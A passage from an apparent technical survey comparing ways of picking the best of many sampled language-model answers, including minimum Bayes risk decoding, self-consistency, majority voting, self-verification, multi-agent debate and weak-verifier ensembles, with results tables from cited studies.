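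In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 translations per sentence from four models, three of them from the Qwen3 family. They graded both MBR and reranking with COMET, which was also the MBR similarity measure. With 128 candidates from a small translation model, about 60% of sentences had at least 95% of the improvement available from 1,024, while others kept improving. Sentences gained more when the model was less certain of each word. This correlation was stronger for MBR (0.57 to 0.69) than for reranking (0.35 to 0.43), but the authors warn that grading MBR with its own measure may explain part of the difference.

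### One judge used in two ways

The translation experiments usually change the scoring network along with the selection rule. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, kept the network fixed. Their main judge was Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to grade answers from 1 to 5, with or without a reference answer. For direct scoring, it graded each candidate alone. For MBR, it graded each candidate using each of the other candidates in turn as the reference, and they averaged the grades.

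Five Llama chat models each generated 30 candidate answers per question. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 varied requests and measures how often an answer beats one from GPT-4, with a correction for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversations, graded from 1 to 10. GPT-4o was the judge for both. The table gives the average improvement over greedy decoding.

| How the answer was picked | AlpacaEval, points | MT-Bench, points |
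|---|---|---|
| MBR with word overlap | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| Direct scoring by Prometheus | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| MBR with Prometheus | 3.62 | 0.28 |

The same judge produced about twice the gain when it compared candidates with each other as when it scored them directly. On MT-Bench, MBR also had a higher average than direct scoring with each of five other judges. The difference was largest for Llama-3-70B, with a gain of 0.41 from MBR and 0.06 from direct scoring.

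Agreement may not explain the whole difference, because MBR used 870 grades per question and direct scoring used only 30. Wu and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the judge's individual mistakes, which could help even if the references contained no useful information. Grades from 1 to 5 also leave many of the 30 candidates tied, while averages of 29 grades can separate them. A fairer comparison would grade each candidate on its own 29 times and average the results, though this would not remove a bias that the judge repeats each time.

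In one of their own comparisons, direct scoring did slightly better than MBR. Starling-RM-7B, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives each candidate a continuous score and can't use a reference. Picking the highest-scoring candidate improved MT-Bench results by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.28 for MBR with Prometheus. Direct scoring is therefore not inherently worse. How well it works depends largely on how well the scorer fits the task and how finely it distinguishes candidates.

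### Where an MBR gain comes from

A vote over final answers uses only the generator's own distribution, but a learned similarity measure adds information about language. In the German example, a measure that treats "closed" and "shut" as synonyms might give the first two translations a similarity of 0.95 and each of them a similarity of 0.5 to the third. The averages would then be 0.82, 0.82 and 0.67, and the wrong translation would drop from joint second place to last. The samples are the same as before, so the change in ranking comes from the information about English in the measure.

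This contribution can go beyond recognising paraphrases. COMET reads the source sentence as well as the two translations, and Prometheus reads the user's question, so either can mark a candidate down for a fault that has nothing to do with the other samples. Suppose, as a simplification, that a measure is the sum of an opinion q about the candidate alone and a true similarity s:

u(y, y′) = q(y) + s(y, y′)

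Averaging over the samples gives

score(y) = q(y) + (1/N) Σ s(y, y′)

Averaging leaves q unchanged. The rule therefore reduces to best-of-N, returning the candidate with the highest q, if s is the same for every pair, and it measures only agreement if q is the same for every candidate. MBR with a learned measure lies somewhere between the two, and its overall accuracy doesn't show where. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) deliberately combines the two and describes how to build a reward model into the similarity measure.

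The judge's prompt can further mix similarity to the reference with the judge's own opinion of the answer's quality. When Wu and colleagues used Llama-3 models as judges, the prompt described the reference as "the best possible answer provided by a human expert", although it was just another sample. It asked the judge to grade the answer's quality and said that a good answer should share the reference's content and style.

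The gain from word overlap is a rough baseline for how much agreement can contribute without much outside knowledge. In the table above, word overlap accounts for 1.33 of the 3.62 points gained on AlpacaEval. The other 2.29 could come from better recognition of paraphrases or from the judge's assessment of each answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

A judge adds no outside knowledge when it is the same model that wrote the candidates. Wu and colleagues include two such cases, shown here with their MT-Bench scores.

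| How the answer was picked | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 7.54 | 8.29 |
| MBR with word overlap | 7.63 | 8.31 |
| Direct scoring by the model itself | 7.60 | 8.35 |
| MBR with the model itself as judge | 7.80 | 8.52 |

Each model gained 0.06 from grading its own answers directly. That is similar to the gain from counting shared words, and too small to distinguish confidently from chance on 80 conversations. The gain was about four times as large when the model graded its answers against each other. This larger gain came from one set of weights, but not from voting alone, because the model had to judge what the answers had in common and may also have judged their quality.

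A model that judges its own output may rely on knowledge it did not gain from learning to generate. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) describes translation models trained to estimate the quality of their own output, so they need no external scorer when used. Their estimates count as self-judgment under the earlier classification, but they depend on extra training in judging.

### Asking the model for the consensus

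Universal self-consistency replaces the many comparisons with a single request for the model to pick the most consistent of the candidate responses. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* reports that this method does about as well as an ordinary vote on mathematics. In one example, where the answer was a list of names, no two candidates gave the same list, and the model chose the one whose names appeared most often across the others. MBR with overlap between lists as its measure would aim for the same result.

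A model asked to pick the answer most consistent with the others has to use its own judgment, so it may prefer an eloquent answer to a common one, which a program that counts answers can't do. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prompt telling the model to ignore quality and correctness and consider only consistency. It is hard to check whether a model follows this instruction on open-ended texts, because there is no count to compare with its choice. In two examples from Kang and colleagues, a model compared the answers step by step on a word problem but named a winner with hardly any explanation on a programming task.

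Choosing by consensus improved open-ended answers. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* tested it with eight samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can elicit popular misconceptions from models. With Google's PaLM 2-L, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.9% for a random sample to 67.7% for the consensus choice, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose from 80.6% to 82.5%.

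Prompting the model to choose the most detailed response sometimes worked better than prompting it to choose the most consistent one. On summaries of government reports, the score for words shared with an expert's summary was 38.5 for a random sample, 40.2 for the most consistent sample and 42.4 for the most detailed. Detail is a property of a single summary, so choosing the most detailed one relies on the model's judgment rather than on agreement between samples. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring, since the experts' summaries were about 500 words long and a detailed summary has more chances to match them.

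On AlpacaEval, Wu and colleagues found that universal self-consistency with 30 candidates improved on greedy decoding by an average of 2.35 points across two Llama-3.1 models, compared with 4.85 points for MBR. MBR used an outside judge and hundreds of separate comparisons, whereas universal self-consistency required the Llama models to find the consensus among their own 30 answers in one reading.

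The model that picks the consensus answer can be less capable than the one that wrote the candidates. In *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B choose the most consistent of five answers on seven benchmarks of reasoning and reading. Average accuracy rose from 68.4% to 69.4% when the much stronger GPT-4o had written the answers, and from 43.4% to 48.4% when Llama had written them itself. The gain may be larger on Llama's own answers because they contained far more mistakes to correct, rather than because Llama judges them better. The main comparison does not include a majority vote over the same five answers, so it does not show how much of the five-point gain voting alone would have produced.

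## Counting against choosing on the same eight samples

Mirzaei compares a model's choice with a majority vote over the same samples, a comparison missing from the experiment with GPT-4o's and Llama's answers. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each generated eight solutions to each of 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The model then read its eight solutions to a question in a single prompt and chose the one it judged most likely to be correct. A program also took a majority vote over the same eight solutions. The two methods differ only in this last step, so any difference in accuracy must come from it.

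### The six results

The table gives each method's accuracy, with the accuracy of one random sample for comparison. The last column is in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model and questions | One sample | Model's choice | Majority vote | Choice minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) |
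| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) |

Choosing did worse than counting in every setting, so the verdict gain was always negative. The four intervals for models smaller than 7B exclude zero, and the two for 7B models include it. Mirzaei's claim that the penalty shrinks steadily as the models grow holds only on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the penalty rose from 11.3 points to 17.3 before falling to 1.3.

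The intervals come from resampling the questions, so they show how much the result might change with other questions from the same benchmarks, but not with eight fresh samples per question.

In an early version of the analysis, choosing appeared to do as well as counting because the scoring code took a vote over the eight solutions instead of using the model's choice. Mirzaei found the error after noticing that two supposedly different accuracies matched to the decimal place.

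### Choosing against one random sample

Choosing among the samples can do worse than voting but still beat picking one at random. Here it beat a random pick in four of the six settings, by 0.6 to 3.4 points, and fell short in the two 3B settings, by 0.4 and 3.7 points.

These differences are all too small to be convincing. The single-sample figures come from a separate pool of 16 solutions per question, and a vote over about eight solutions from that pool differs from the vote in the table by up to 3.2 points. Drawing different samples can therefore be enough to produce differences of this size.

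Below 7B, the model's choice was about as accurate as a random pick. On GSM8K, voting raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 9.2 points over a single sample, while choosing raised it by 1.2. The best sign that the verdicts had some value is the 7B model's result on MATH-500, where choosing gained 3.4 points and voting gained 4.8.

### What happened when the choice and the vote differed

The model's choice matched the majority answer on 63% to 95% of questions, depending on the setting, so it could gain or lose accuracy relative to majority voting only on the rest. Mirzaei reports the number of disagreements and how often the model was right when exactly one of the two answers was correct. These figures and the accuracies give the following counts, each out of 150 questions.

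| Model and questions | Disagreements | Only the choice right | Only the vote right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 30 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 55 | 2 | 19 | 34 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 17 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 48 | 1 | 27 | 20 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 18 |

Across all six settings, overriding the majority changed 11 answers from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. About half of the overrides made no difference because both answers were wrong.

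The model's choice matched the majority vote on 80% of questions, which Mirzaei takes as a sign that the choice is meaningful. This is weak evidence, because a randomly picked sample would also match the vote most of the time. One sample from the 1.5B model is right on about 70% of GSM8K questions, and the vote is usually right on those questions too. A random pick would therefore match the vote on perhaps 70% of questions, plus those where both give the same wrong answer.

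### Preference for the first candidate

The smallest model, with 1.5B parameters, picked the first of the eight solutions about three quarters of the time. The solutions are independent draws from the same model, so the first is no more likely to be correct than the others. Always picking the first would give the accuracy of one random sample, and the 1.5B model's choices were only slightly more accurate than that.

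Such a preference is common and seems to depend heavily on whether the model reasons before it answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by putting the correct option in the same position for every question. When Qwen3-1.7B answered directly, its accuracy differed by 15.3 points between the best and worst positions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the difference to 5.1 points.

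Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less biased, but this is less clear when models answer directly. Qwen3-235B still varied by 12.1 points when answering directly, compared with 2.7 with reasoning. Exam options are also much shorter than full solutions. Longer lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' selections moved towards the start of the list as the number of candidates grew, and that smaller models favoured early positions especially strongly.

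### Would a larger model overtake the vote?

Mirzaei argues that the gap closed at 7B because the model disagreed with the majority less often, not because its overrides became reliable. If so, a larger untrained model would match the accuracy of majority voting but not exceed it. Mirzaei offers this as a prediction to test, and there is little evidence for it. At 7B, exactly one of the two answers was correct in only 11 disagreements, and the model was right in three of them. Eleven fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly more than a fifth of the time.

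The MATH-500 results are also harder to interpret because a limit of 1,024 tokens per solution cut off many long solutions before they reached an answer. On the 109 questions where every method gave a readable answer, the 7B model's choice was 2.7 points better than voting with the same number of tokens. Those questions are probably easier than average, so this result doesn't replace the main one, but it makes the prediction less certain.

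The prompt may matter more than either of these. It limited the model's reply to the number of the best solution, which left no room to check any of them. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models to analyse the candidates before choosing. The table shows their results for untrained Qwen3 models choosing among eight of their own solutions, averaged over three mathematics competitions.

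| Model | One sample | Model's choice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.5% | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 73.5% | 70.2% |

The smallest model again gained almost nothing from choosing. However, choosing matched voting for the 4B model and beat it by 3.3 points for the 8B model, which Mirzaei's prediction would not suggest. Two of the three competitions have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score on either by more than three points.

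A larger test had a similar result. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) gave QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, 64 of its own solutions to each of 256 competition problems. The model compared summaries of the solutions 16 at a time, then compared the four winners. Its accuracy was 72.1%, against 68.4% for majority voting. The prompt told the model to group the solutions by final answer first, so some of its success may come from counting. But it must have correctly overridden the majority on some problems to score higher than the vote.

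Mirzaei's result therefore applies to small models from 2024 that give a quick verdict when given one particular prompt. It does not extend to verifiers trained to judge, even at about 7B, and some of these have beaten the vote. It is also limited to mathematics. Mirzaei notes that a model's criticism of its own work may be more useful in open-ended writing, where majority voting is not available.

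### Debate compared with a vote on the initial answers

Multi-agent debate combines counting and judgment in a different way. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. A majority vote over the revised answers decides the result. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared this with a vote on the agents' initial answers, using five agents and seven benchmarks that covered arithmetic, word problems, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences.

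| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the initial answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of nine debate formats | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain usually credited to debate. On these averages, voting without debate did better than voting after it. For Qwen, the whole difference comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting alone scored 99% and the best debate format scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks the two were nearly level, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, voting alone is still 2.3 points ahead when the arithmetic questions are excluded.

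Giving each Qwen agent a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer made the debate more like a vote and raised average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer. The agent gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading a set of answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears.

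Suppose an agent's weights add up to A and it gives the correct answer with probability p, so the correct answer has weight pA. The agent reads n answers, each correct with the same probability p. On average pn of them are correct, so

expected new probability = (pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

If an agent gives the correct answer a weight of 4 out of 10 and then reads five answers, two of them will be correct on average, so the weight becomes 6 out of 15, which is still 40%. The agent may see four correct answers and move up to 53%, or none and drop to 27%, but these changes cancel out on average. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale.

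The theorem concerns a single agent's chance of being right, not the accuracy of the final vote. Debate can lower the vote's accuracy without changing each agent's chance of being right, because agents that have read the same answers tend to give the same answer, so their vote combines less independent information. In Mirzaei's own debate runs, all three agents agreed after two rounds on 48% to 91% of questions.

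As evidence for the theorem, Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat over five rounds. This was true on most benchmarks, but Qwen's average on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, a lone Qwen agent scored 81.4%, while the average in round 1 was only 54.0%. Round 1 probably refers to the answers after the first exchange, not the initial answers. If so, the series leaves out the largest change, and the first exchange lowered accuracy considerably rather than having no effect.

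### Where the argument could fail

The equation assumes that the answers an agent reads are correct, on average, as often as its own. This is true when identical agents all read each other, but Choi and colleagues show that it can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a line or ring. The equation also assumes a fixed list of possible answers, and *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list.

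A more serious objection is that agents in this model only count answers and never check whether an argument is sound, so the theorem assumes that debate involves no judgment. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for each agent's private critique of what it reads, and shows that accuracy drifts upwards if the critiques tend to favour the truth. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, get a similar result when agents state their confidence and give more weight to confident answers, provided that confident answers are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also cites a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat majority voting under other assumptions.

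Experiments can test whether real agents judge what they read. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no upward drift in debates between Qwen2.5-3B agents, but a lasting gain over the vote with Qwen3-4B. They also showed agents either a correct or an incorrect line of reasoning of the same length, with all stated answers removed. The agents' odds of favouring the right answer were at least seven times higher with the correct reasoning. This shows that agents respond to more than counts, but not that they can tell good reasoning from bad. An agent that believed every argument would show the same pattern, because correct reasoning would lead it towards the right answer and incorrect reasoning would lead it away.

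Their accuracy figures are better evidence of judgment. Across four groups of agents and five benchmarks, a vote on the initial answers scored 76.1%. Adding a final judging step to the vote raised this only to 76.5%. The same step after three rounds of debate gave 78.5%. The count-only model does not predict those two extra points.

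## When a verdict is strong enough to overturn a vote

A vote count is evidence about which answer is right, so if three of four samples agree, a judge that prefers the fourth has to be reliable enough to outweigh the count. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues work out how reliable the judge must be in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, and then compare two judges on the same candidates.

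### One set of samples, two checkers

Three solvers, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B, answered problems from GSM8K. Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B also answered problems from MATH-500 and from JEEBench, which draws on an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. About half of the problems were originals, and the rest were copies in which a model had altered one condition, often so that the obvious method gave a wrong answer.

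Each solver wrote four solutions per problem, and every selection method used the same four. If all four agreed, the procedure returned their answer without checking it. This happened on 74% of GSM8K problems, 38% of MATH-500 problems and 10% of JEEBench problems.

When the samples disagreed, a checker received one solution for each distinct answer. The prompt left out the vote counts so the checker could not follow the majority. For each solution, the checker quoted the facts and conditions the method relied on, compared them with the problem statement, and gave a verdict of sound or flawed. A short program then returned the sound solution with the most votes, or the majority answer if no solution was sound.

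Agrawal and colleagues ran this procedure once with each solver checking its own work and once with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, checking every solver's work. They used the same prompt, candidates, candidate order and decision rule both times.

### The odds a verdict has to beat

The odds that an answer is right are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability of being right. A verdict's likelihood ratio is the share of correct solutions that the checker calls sound, divided by the share of wrong solutions that it calls sound. By Bayes' rule, a sound verdict multiplies a solution's odds by this ratio. The challenger therefore overtakes the majority answer when

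ratio × odds(challenger) > odds(majority)

which means that

ratio > odds(majority) / odds(challenger)

On a development set from GSM8K, answers with one, two or three of the four votes were right 9.7%, 51.1% and 77.8% of the time, which gives odds of about 0.11, 1.05 and 3.5. A verdict therefore needs a ratio of about 32 to overturn a 3–1 split, and about 10 to promote a single-vote answer over a two-vote one. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough. The two checkers' ratios were very different.

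| Questions and checker | Correct solutions called sound | Wrong solutions called sound | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, the solver itself | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 |
| MATH-500, the solver itself | 56.3% | 43.3% | 1.3 |
| MATH-500, gpt-oss-120b | 60.8% | 5.2% | 11.8 |
| JEEBench, the solver itself | 44.6% | 42.5% | 1.1 |
| JEEBench, gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 0.5% | 48.9 |

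The solvers' main weakness was approving wrong solutions. In one altered problem, Sara earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The solver copied out that condition correctly, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. In 83% of 41 self-checks on problems altered to defeat the obvious method, the solver discussed the altered condition but approved a solution that misused it.

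The formula is too strict. It raises the challenger's odds without lowering the majority answer's, although the two answers cannot both be right. Suppose that in 1,000 splits the majority answer is right 778 times, the challenger 97 times and neither 125 times. At the GSM8K rates in the table, a solver would call the challenger sound in 55 of the 97 cases where it is right and in 284 of the 778 where the majority is right. Switching on those verdicts would therefore correct 55 answers but replace 284 correct answers with wrong ones. With gpt-oss-120b, those counts would be 84 and 14. Switching breaks even when the solver is 778 / 97, or about 8, times as likely to call the challenger sound when the challenger is right as when the majority is right. The formula puts this ratio at 32.

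The solvers fall well short of either threshold. Even when a solver also calls the majority answer flawed, the combined evidence on GSM8K has a ratio of at most 2.3. The choice of threshold matters more for gpt-oss-120b. On MATH-500, the original formula requires a ratio of 28 in a 3–1 split, far above 11.8, yet gpt-oss-120b overturned five such majorities and was right each time. This is partly because the decision rule never overturned a majority answer that the checker had called sound, so each of the five reversals rested on two verdicts.

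Most of the overturned majorities were weaker. On MATH-500, 67 of the 72 had at most two votes. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a trained verifier, which helped only when correct answers were in the minority.

### Results with each checker

The table shows accuracy on all problems, including those on which the four samples agreed.

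| How the answer was picked | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 85.1% | 51.6% | 20.5% |
| Majority vote over four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Universal self-consistency | 89.3% | 56.8% | 22.0% |
| Structured check by the solver | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Structured check by gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Free-form choice by gpt-oss-120b | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
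| Coverage | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Self-checking lowered accuracy by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points compared with the vote (calculated before rounding), although the JEEBench loss could be chance (p = 0.078). On GSM8K, it erased the entire gain from voting. Mirzaei's prompt left small models no room to check their work before choosing, but these solvers wrote out a check of each solution and still did worse than the vote.

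The same procedure with gpt-oss-120b gained 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. Across the three benchmarks, it corrected 148 majority answers and spoiled four.

A simpler prompt, which let gpt-oss-120b reason freely and name the correct solution or none, did better still, beating the vote by 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points. The structured check did worse mainly because it rejected correct solutions. On JEEBench it approved only a quarter of them, and Agrawal and colleagues could not determine why. They tried the free-form prompt only with gpt-oss-120b, so some of the loss from self-checking may come from a format that small models handle badly.

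The altered problems may also favour gpt-oss-120b, because it was one of the two models that vetted them, and a problem passed only if gpt-oss-120b had solved it correctly. But the result holds on the original problems, where the structured check gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points and the free-form choice gained 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2.

### What the outside gain measures

These gains depend on the ability of gpt-oss-120b, so only the self-check results are evidence about whether the solvers judge better than they generate. A ratio of 1.6 means a solver's verdicts on GSM8K contained some information about correctness, but much less than the vote count did.

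Even for gpt-oss-120b, the gain may not come from checking, because a strong model can solve the problem itself and then pick the candidate that matches. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy when it answers alone, which is needed to tell whether selection was useful at all. The altered problems would be no use for this comparison, since gpt-oss-120b had already solved them all. On the original MATH-500 problems, the solvers' coverage was 70.1%. If gpt-oss-120b can solve more than that alone, which seems likely for a reasoning model of its size, asking it directly would beat any method of choosing among the smaller models' answers.

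The other missing control is a vote over eight samples, which would use the extra computation for more votes instead of checking. The fourth vote added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on the three benchmarks, and Agrawal and colleagues doubt that four more would match the gain from checking.

This looks too confident for MATH-500. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark. Its single-sample accuracy was 52.8%, close to that of the solvers here, and voting raised it to 58.2% with four samples and 67.3% with sixteen. Voting over eight samples might therefore have achieved much of the 5.9-point gain from the structured check, though probably not all of the 9.6-point gain from free-form judging.

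### Universal self-consistency on mathematics

Universal self-consistency changed accuracy by +0.9, +0.4 and −1.9 points compared with the vote, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Earlier and later results on mathematics are mostly similar when there are few samples. The first four rows below come from *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* and the last four from Ontalvilla and colleagues.

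| Model and questions | Samples | One random sample | Universal self-consistency | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 8 | 82.9% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 8 | 28.0% | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 8 | 68.5% | 77.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MATH | 8 | 26.3% | 38.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 4 | 52.8% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 16 | 52.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
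| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 4 | 84.5% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 8 | 84.5% | 88.3% | 88.8% |

The prompt asks for the consensus, so a large gain over one sample could come from counting answers rather than from good judgment. Models seem to count less accurately as the list of samples grows. With sixteen samples, Llama scored 7.3 points below the majority vote, and PaLM 2-L's accuracy on GSM8K also dropped when the number of samples rose from eight to sixteen.

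Qwen3-8B with four samples is the exception, scoring 1.9 points above the vote. Four votes often end in a tie, which a program has to break by an arbitrary rule, whereas a model can compare the solutions. That might explain why the advantage disappeared with eight samples, but Ontalvilla and colleagues did not test this.

### Checking solutions from the same family and from others

Unlike the solvers, gpt-oss-120b is a large reasoning model from a different developer, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences made its verdicts better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) examined the role of model family by testing 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

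Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's single-sample accuracy. They intend it to predict the result of rejection sampling, in which a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. Because the baseline is one sample rather than a vote, a positive gain is much easier to reach. If a solver is right half the time, a verifier with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 raises the share of correct solutions from 50% to 62%. The same ratio would be too low to overturn a 3–1 majority on GSM8K.

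Verifier gain can also overstate the benefit because it pools all the questions. Suppose a solver is always right on one question and always wrong on another, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and one in ten wrong solutions. Ten of every eleven accepted solutions are then correct, which gives a verifier gain of 41 points. Rejection sampling would not improve accuracy, because the solver would keep trying on the second question until the verifier accepted a wrong answer. In tests with up to ten attempts per question, verifier gain still correlated with the measured improvement, so it is probably more useful for ranking pairs of models than for estimating their accuracy gains.

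On average, the gain was smallest when models checked themselves, somewhat larger when they checked models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. The newer reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If the models do check as they solve, a separate verdict would mostly repeat a judgment that had already shaped the answer.

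Another explanation is that similar models make similar mistakes. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis, this time measuring similarity by the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text. Greater similarity again went with a lower gain across families (slope −0.183), but within families the slope was slightly positive (0.043).

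Some of the difference between families may reflect how good the solvers were. A strong model checking its own answers has few errors to find, and those are probably hard to spot. Weaker models from other families make more errors, many of them likely obvious. A fairer test would compare verifiers on solvers of equal accuracy whose mistakes are equally hard to detect.

Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming. If so, the apparent ease of checking is not enough reason to assume that a model's verdicts are better than its answers.

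### Combining many weak verifiers

Weak verdicts can outweigh a vote if there are enough of them and their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. Eight independent verdicts, each with a ratio of 1.6, have a combined ratio of about 43, which would overturn a 3–1 split even under the stricter formula. Eight verdicts from one model are unlikely to be independent, so this approach needs different verifiers.

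*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a method called Weaver. Weaver combines 33 verifiers, some of them language models prompted to judge answers and others reward models, networks trained to score answers. It converts each score into a yes or no and discards verifiers that say yes or no too often. It then estimates how accurate the remaining verifiers are from how often each pair agrees. If their errors are independent, that frequency depends only on the accuracy of the two verifiers and the overall share of correct solutions. Weaver then combines the verdicts using Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers, and returns the solution with the highest probability of being correct.

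The generator was Llama-3.3-70B, with 100 samples per question. The table shows average accuracy over MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of exam questions.

| How the answer was picked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Llama checks its own solutions in detail | 68.2% |
| Llama approves or rejects separate aspects of each solution | 71.6% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
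| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average of 66.9% for the detailed self-check, but the four benchmark scores they list for it average 68.2%. With either figure, both methods that relied on Llama's own verdicts did worse than the vote. Weaver beat the vote by 15.5 points, about four times the vote's own gain of 3.8 points.

Nearly all of that gain from verdicts comes from models other than the generator, Llama-3.3-70B. The judges tested include Llama-3.3-70B itself, but also the reasoning model QwQ-32B and others from different families. The verifiers are "weak" in that they are imperfect, but some may well judge mathematics better than the generator does.

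Weaver also needs some correct answers to set its thresholds. In one comparison, its average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold, 84.5% with correct answers for 1% of the questions, and 87.5% with correct answers for 5%. All three are well above the accuracy of majority voting.

The verifiers do not have to be larger than the generator. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and no verifier above 8 billion parameters, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting. Many of these verifiers were reward models, though, which are trained specifically to score answers.

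## Two hundred samples per question from Gemini 1.5 Pro

Zhao and colleagues also beat majority voting, but they used a single model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, instead of Weaver's many outside verifiers. Gemini wrote 200 solutions to each question and then judged them itself. It had no extra training, answer key or tools, so any gain over majority voting had to come from its own judgments.

### How the search works

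The model first answers the question 200 times at a temperature of 1.5. This is higher than usual, but in a small test on MATH, temperatures from 0.2 to 2 made little difference.

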